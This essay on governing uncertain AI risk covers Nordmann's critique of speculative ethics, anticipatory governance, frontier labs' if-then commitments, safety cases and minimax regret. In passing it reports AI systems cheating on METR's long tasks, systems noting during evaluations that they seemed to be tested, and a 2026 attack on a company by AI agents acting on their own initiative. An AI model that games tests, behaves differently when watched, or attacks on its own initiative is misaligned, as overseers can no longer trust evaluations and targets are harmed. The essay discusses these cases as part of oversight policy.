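Bareis and colleagues criticise papers on AI extinction using Nordmann's phrase about foreshortening the conditional, which he coined when writing about nanotechnology. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, discusses writers who said that if nanotechnology ever connected brains to machines, the machines might read our thoughts, so we needed to protect mental privacy. These writers called for action now on the basis of something that may never happen.

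He thinks this reasoning is credulous and wastes ethical attention, which he regards as scarce. While ethicists worried about mind-reading, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He also thinks we can't sensibly evaluate the lives of people whom technology has made quite different from us. He would have us ask why we should accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring. That means asking how credible the promise is and whether the technology solves a problem that people recognise.

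Nordmann accepts some warnings, such as those about global warming, because scientists have measured the trend and its continuation doesn't depend on any new invention. In his account, politicians and the public first made sure the danger was real and then began looking for ways to slow or stop it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life under water.

One of Nordmann's examples can be partly tested. A workshop on brain–computer interfaces had noted that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. According to its minutes, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thought no trend led there, because a thought has a meaning and science had not found meanings in the brain. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and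 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. The workshop was right about the direction of progress but too optimistic about the date. Nordmann was right that these devices don't read thoughts, since they decode the patient's attempts to move the muscles used in speech. Lawmakers who ignored the subject in 2007 probably lost little, because they still had many years to take it up.

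They may have less time with AI. Nordmann also criticised Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption, and that we should therefore consider the possibility that it will exist by then. He accused Bostrom of treating an unproven possibility as if it were as likely as not. But Bostrom had asked only that people consider it, and the median date for human-level AI given by AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey was before 2050. The researchers may be wrong, but futurists are no longer the only people who take the possibility seriously.

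Loi and colleagues apply a similar approach to AI. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing how an AI system will affect fundamental rights before an authority uses it, and includes the people affected in the assessment. It also investigates particular systems. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates. Fixing this fault does not require predicting when AGI will arrive. Loi and colleagues add that such work may also reduce the larger danger, because a society that lets rights and democracy decay will find it harder to cooperate against any threat. They admit that nobody has yet done the research needed to show how often forecasters overlook dangers of this kind.

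The main objection is that it may be too late to prepare for a danger once it is present. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anticipatory ethics* argues that ethical analysis is most useful in advance, so that policy doesn't lag behind technology, although it accepts that nobody can know much about a technology that is just emerging. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. If a law takes three years to go from first draft to final vote, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will have grown 512-fold by the vote, and a law written for the AI of the first draft will be badly out of date.

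Nordmann has a good reply, but it concedes a lot. He says we can recognise reasonable extrapolations without judging how plausible they are, for example by checking whether they guide research that somebody is already funding. In 2007 this test excluded most talk of immortality. Today several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build AGI, so by the same test AGI is a present concern. Nordmann could then ask what these companies are promising, who would benefit, and whether anyone wants it. But to answer the last question properly, he would have to consider what would happen if they succeeded.

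### Several futures, none of them predicted

In the 2000s David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues developed anticipatory governance, a way to consider such questions without choosing one answer. They tried it on nanotechnology. It combines three activities. Researchers and outsiders write several scenarios in which a technology develops differently. Members of the public discuss the scenarios and say what they would want or refuse. Social scientists and philosophers work inside laboratories, where they ask engineers about their choices while the engineers can still change them. Guston has compared this to physical exercise, which makes people stronger even when they don't know what they will have to lift.

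In 2008 his centre helped organise a forum on human enhancement for about 75 people at six sites around the United States. They read background material, met in person, questioned experts online for several weeks and wrote recommendations. A forum like this can let people influence a technology before they own it, whereas the Minitel users Feenberg describes changed Minitel only after they had the terminals. But nobody had to follow the forum's recommendations, so it could prepare the public well without giving them a say in decisions.

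Scenarios can include effects that forecasts of AI usually leave out. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) distinguishes hard impacts from soft ones. A hard impact is a measurable harm with a clear cause, such as a reactor explosion. A soft impact is a change in people's relationships, habits or values. The contraceptive pill contributed to a change in sexual morality that religious authorities had feared and that most Dutch people later welcomed. Swierstra wants people to develop "moral resilience", an ability to revise some norms without giving up on morality. Extinction is a hard impact, and estimates of its likelihood don't cover soft impacts such as whether children who grow up with artificial companions will want human friends. A public forum could usefully discuss that question.

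Anticipatory governance requires someone to predict which scenarios are worth discussing, though not which one will happen. Jedlička lists five kinds of social process that could redirect AI, including political mobilisation, differences between regimes, and people's attachment to AI systems or resentment of them. Even if each process could go only two ways, there would be 2⁵ = 32 futures, too many for a forum to discuss in a month. The organisers will choose three or four, and participants are likely to treat those as the only possibilities. *AI 2027* narrows the choice in the same way by presenting two endings.

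Brey (2021) warns that speculations about future technology have often been wrong, and that ethicists who rely on them may study the wrong issues. Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* makes a more basic objection, that people can prepare for the future without knowing anything about it. Firefighters train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers prepare for a child running after a ball. These accidents can happen in the world as it is, because something similar has happened before. Trying to imagine a transformed world is different, he thinks, because its inhabitants will have values we can't share in advance. It can also distract people, as when experts who expected new science to decide the future of energy overlooked fracking, an old idea.

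Guston answered that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann thinks people are freer if they discuss scenarios as alternatives to the present, ones they might like or dislike. If they call the same scenarios possible futures, he says, they can only expect them, prepare for them or try to prevent them.

The two men disagree less about practice than this suggests. A citizens' forum could discuss the same scenario under either description. Some AI risks now also require Nordmann's kind of training. Before July 2026, an attack on a company by a group of AI agents acting on its own initiative was hypothetical. Now that it has happened, security teams can train for it as firefighters train for fires. Human extinction will never have a precedent, so people can think about it only through Guston's kind of exercise, a forecast, or something like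 Dupuy's projected time.

Public discussion also depends on the assumption that the public can make a difference. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, reports the view of Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, that an observer may regard technology's course as fixed, open or partly constrained, but people who have to act must assume they can shape it. They could be wrong, but without that assumption there would be no reason to hold a public discussion.

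### Commitments that evidence triggers

Companies that build the most advanced AI have adopted a more mechanical approach called an if-then commitment. A company commits in advance to apply certain safeguards, or to stop, if a system shows a certain dangerous ability. This keeps the "if" that Nordmann accuses others of dropping, and the company doesn't need to predict when, or whether, the ability will appear.

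1. The company names an ability that could cause grave harm, such as helping amateurs make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, which is a level of that ability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It tests each new system for signs that the system is near the threshold.
4. If the system is too near, the company strengthens the safeguards before going further, or stops.

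Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published policies of this kind in 2023 and 2024 and have revised them since. OpenAI's April 2025 version required adequate safeguards before release for a system with "High" ability, and also during development for one with "Critical" ability. A system had High ability to improve AI if it could help every OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable research engineer would. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra at this level.

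One sign of the Critical level was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time anyone observed this, the company would already have been developing AI at that speed for months, so the trigger could easily come too late.

Safety cases apply similar reasoning but put the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how AI developers might write them. A developer could argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even without them. The first argument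 is the easiest to make, but it stops working as AI improves.

Safety cases can fail badly if people write them to satisfy a rule. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that writes its own safety case has an even stronger reason to reach a favourable conclusion, so someone independent has to examine it.

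If-then commitments still require a short-term forecast of how quickly AI will improve. Suppose a company decides that a system able to complete 1,000-hour tasks would need new safeguards, which would take a year to build, and the company tests its systems every six months. A system might pass the trigger for starting that work just after a test, so the trigger has to be low enough to give 18 months' warning.

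| Doubling time of task length | Growth in 18 months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 168 hours |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 44 hours |
| 3.6 months | 32-fold | 31 hours |

In November 2026, the best systems could complete tasks about a working week long. On the slowest of these trends, the company would have plenty of time, and on the fastest, it should already have started work. People who disagree about the pace of AI will therefore still disagree about where to put the trigger, but now about the next 18 months rather than the next few decades.

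Tests may also fail to keep up with AI systems, as METR's trouble with long tasks and cheating showed. Some systems have also written during evaluations that they seemed to be being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it.

Rare failures are a separate problem that longer tasks won't solve. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a dangerous failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if customers use it a million times a day, a failure rate just below 1% would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous failures daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a dangerous failure.

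A company can deal with weak tests by deciding in advance what to do when the results are unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model could. This rule gives protection when tests fall behind the models. It will also cause false alarms, and frequent ones will make a company more inclined to relax the rule.

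Competition makes this worse. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy and would no longer promise a pause unless it had a significant lead. If a company can change a trigger when its rivals are close, the trigger may fail in the situation it was designed for.

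A defender can answthat the problem is that the promises are voluntary, and that governments can put triggers into law. California's SB 53 is a small step toward this, since the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety plan. But the developer writes the plan and may later rewrite it. A law with fixed thresholds would bind competitors equally, at least within one country. However, legislators would have to set the thresholds years in advance, so they would need a longer forecast than the company does.

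Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change, but they are also working on an evidence-based warning system of their own. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says they plan to turn their project for comparing AI agents into one that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They stress that it will measure the present without making predictions. They also warn that reaching such a threshold is necessary for a large effect but may not be sufficient. A regulator could use the same measurements without first deciding whether their forecast or that of *AI 2027* is right.

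### Minimax regret and the price of acting early

Whether waiting for such evidence is wise depends on how much harm a late start would do. Minimax regret, a rule from decision theory that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a way to choose between options without using probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best option in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

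Suppose a government can act early against AI risk or wait. Acting early leads to a loss of 10 units whether AI progress is slow or fast. Waiting leads to no loss if progress is slow and a loss of 100 units if it is fast.

| Option | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

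The rule favours acting early, because the most the government can regret is having spent 10 units for nothing. A government that prefers to use probabilities will usually agree. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, waiting loses 100*p* units on average, so acting early is better whenever *p* is above 10%. People who put the chance of fast progress at 15% and at 70% can therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

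Suppose instead that acting early costs 60. The largest regret from acting early rises to 60 and the largest regret from waiting falls to 40, so the rule favours waiting. Acting early now has the lower average cost only if *p* is above 60%. The person who says 15% will want to wait and the person who says 70% will want to act, so the choice depends on the forecast again.

Minimax regret still gives an answer in this case, but it doesn't really avoid the forecast. Let *c* be the loss from acting early and *L* the loss from waiting if progress is fast. The largest possible regret is *c* for acting early and *L* − *c* for waiting, so acting early minimizes it when *c* is less than half of *L*. A person who thought fast and slow progress equally likely would make the same choice, so someone who uses the rule here because nobody knows the odds acts as though they were even.

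The answer also depends on which possibilities people list. In the earlier case, acting early causes a loss of 10. Someone could add a possibility in which it lets a reckless rival take the lead and causes a loss of 200, while waiting causes no loss. The largest regret of acting early would then be 200, and the rule would favour waiting, however improbable this possibility is. Someone else could reverse the answer again by adding one in which waiting leads to extinction. To prevent this, people have to agree on which possibilities are too unlikely to count, which requires a judgement about probability.

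A third option can help more than a better rule. Suppose that acting early still means a loss of 60 units, but the government can prepare for a loss of 3, perhaps by training inspectors and planning how it would halt a dangerous system. If progress is fast, the total loss from the preparation and the remaining damage is 30. Preparing is then better than acting early in every case, and better on average than waiting if fast progress is more than about 4% likely. Much of what the two groups agreed on in their joint statement is preparation of this sort, as are circuit breakers, tests and incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic intervention because they think it would do great harm if AI turned out to be normal, which in effect assigns a large loss to acting early.

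Policymakers can therefore do without a precise forecast when the same option is best across the whole range of probabilities that informed people defend. They can also postpone a decision if evidence will arrive early enough to act on, as the table of triggers illustrates. A year-long halt to all advanced AI development does not easily meet either condition. It would have large downsides, and the people who want it fear that clear evidence of danger would come too late. Anyone who supports or opposes such a halt therefore has to estimate roughly how likely fast and dangerous progress is, and defend the estimate.
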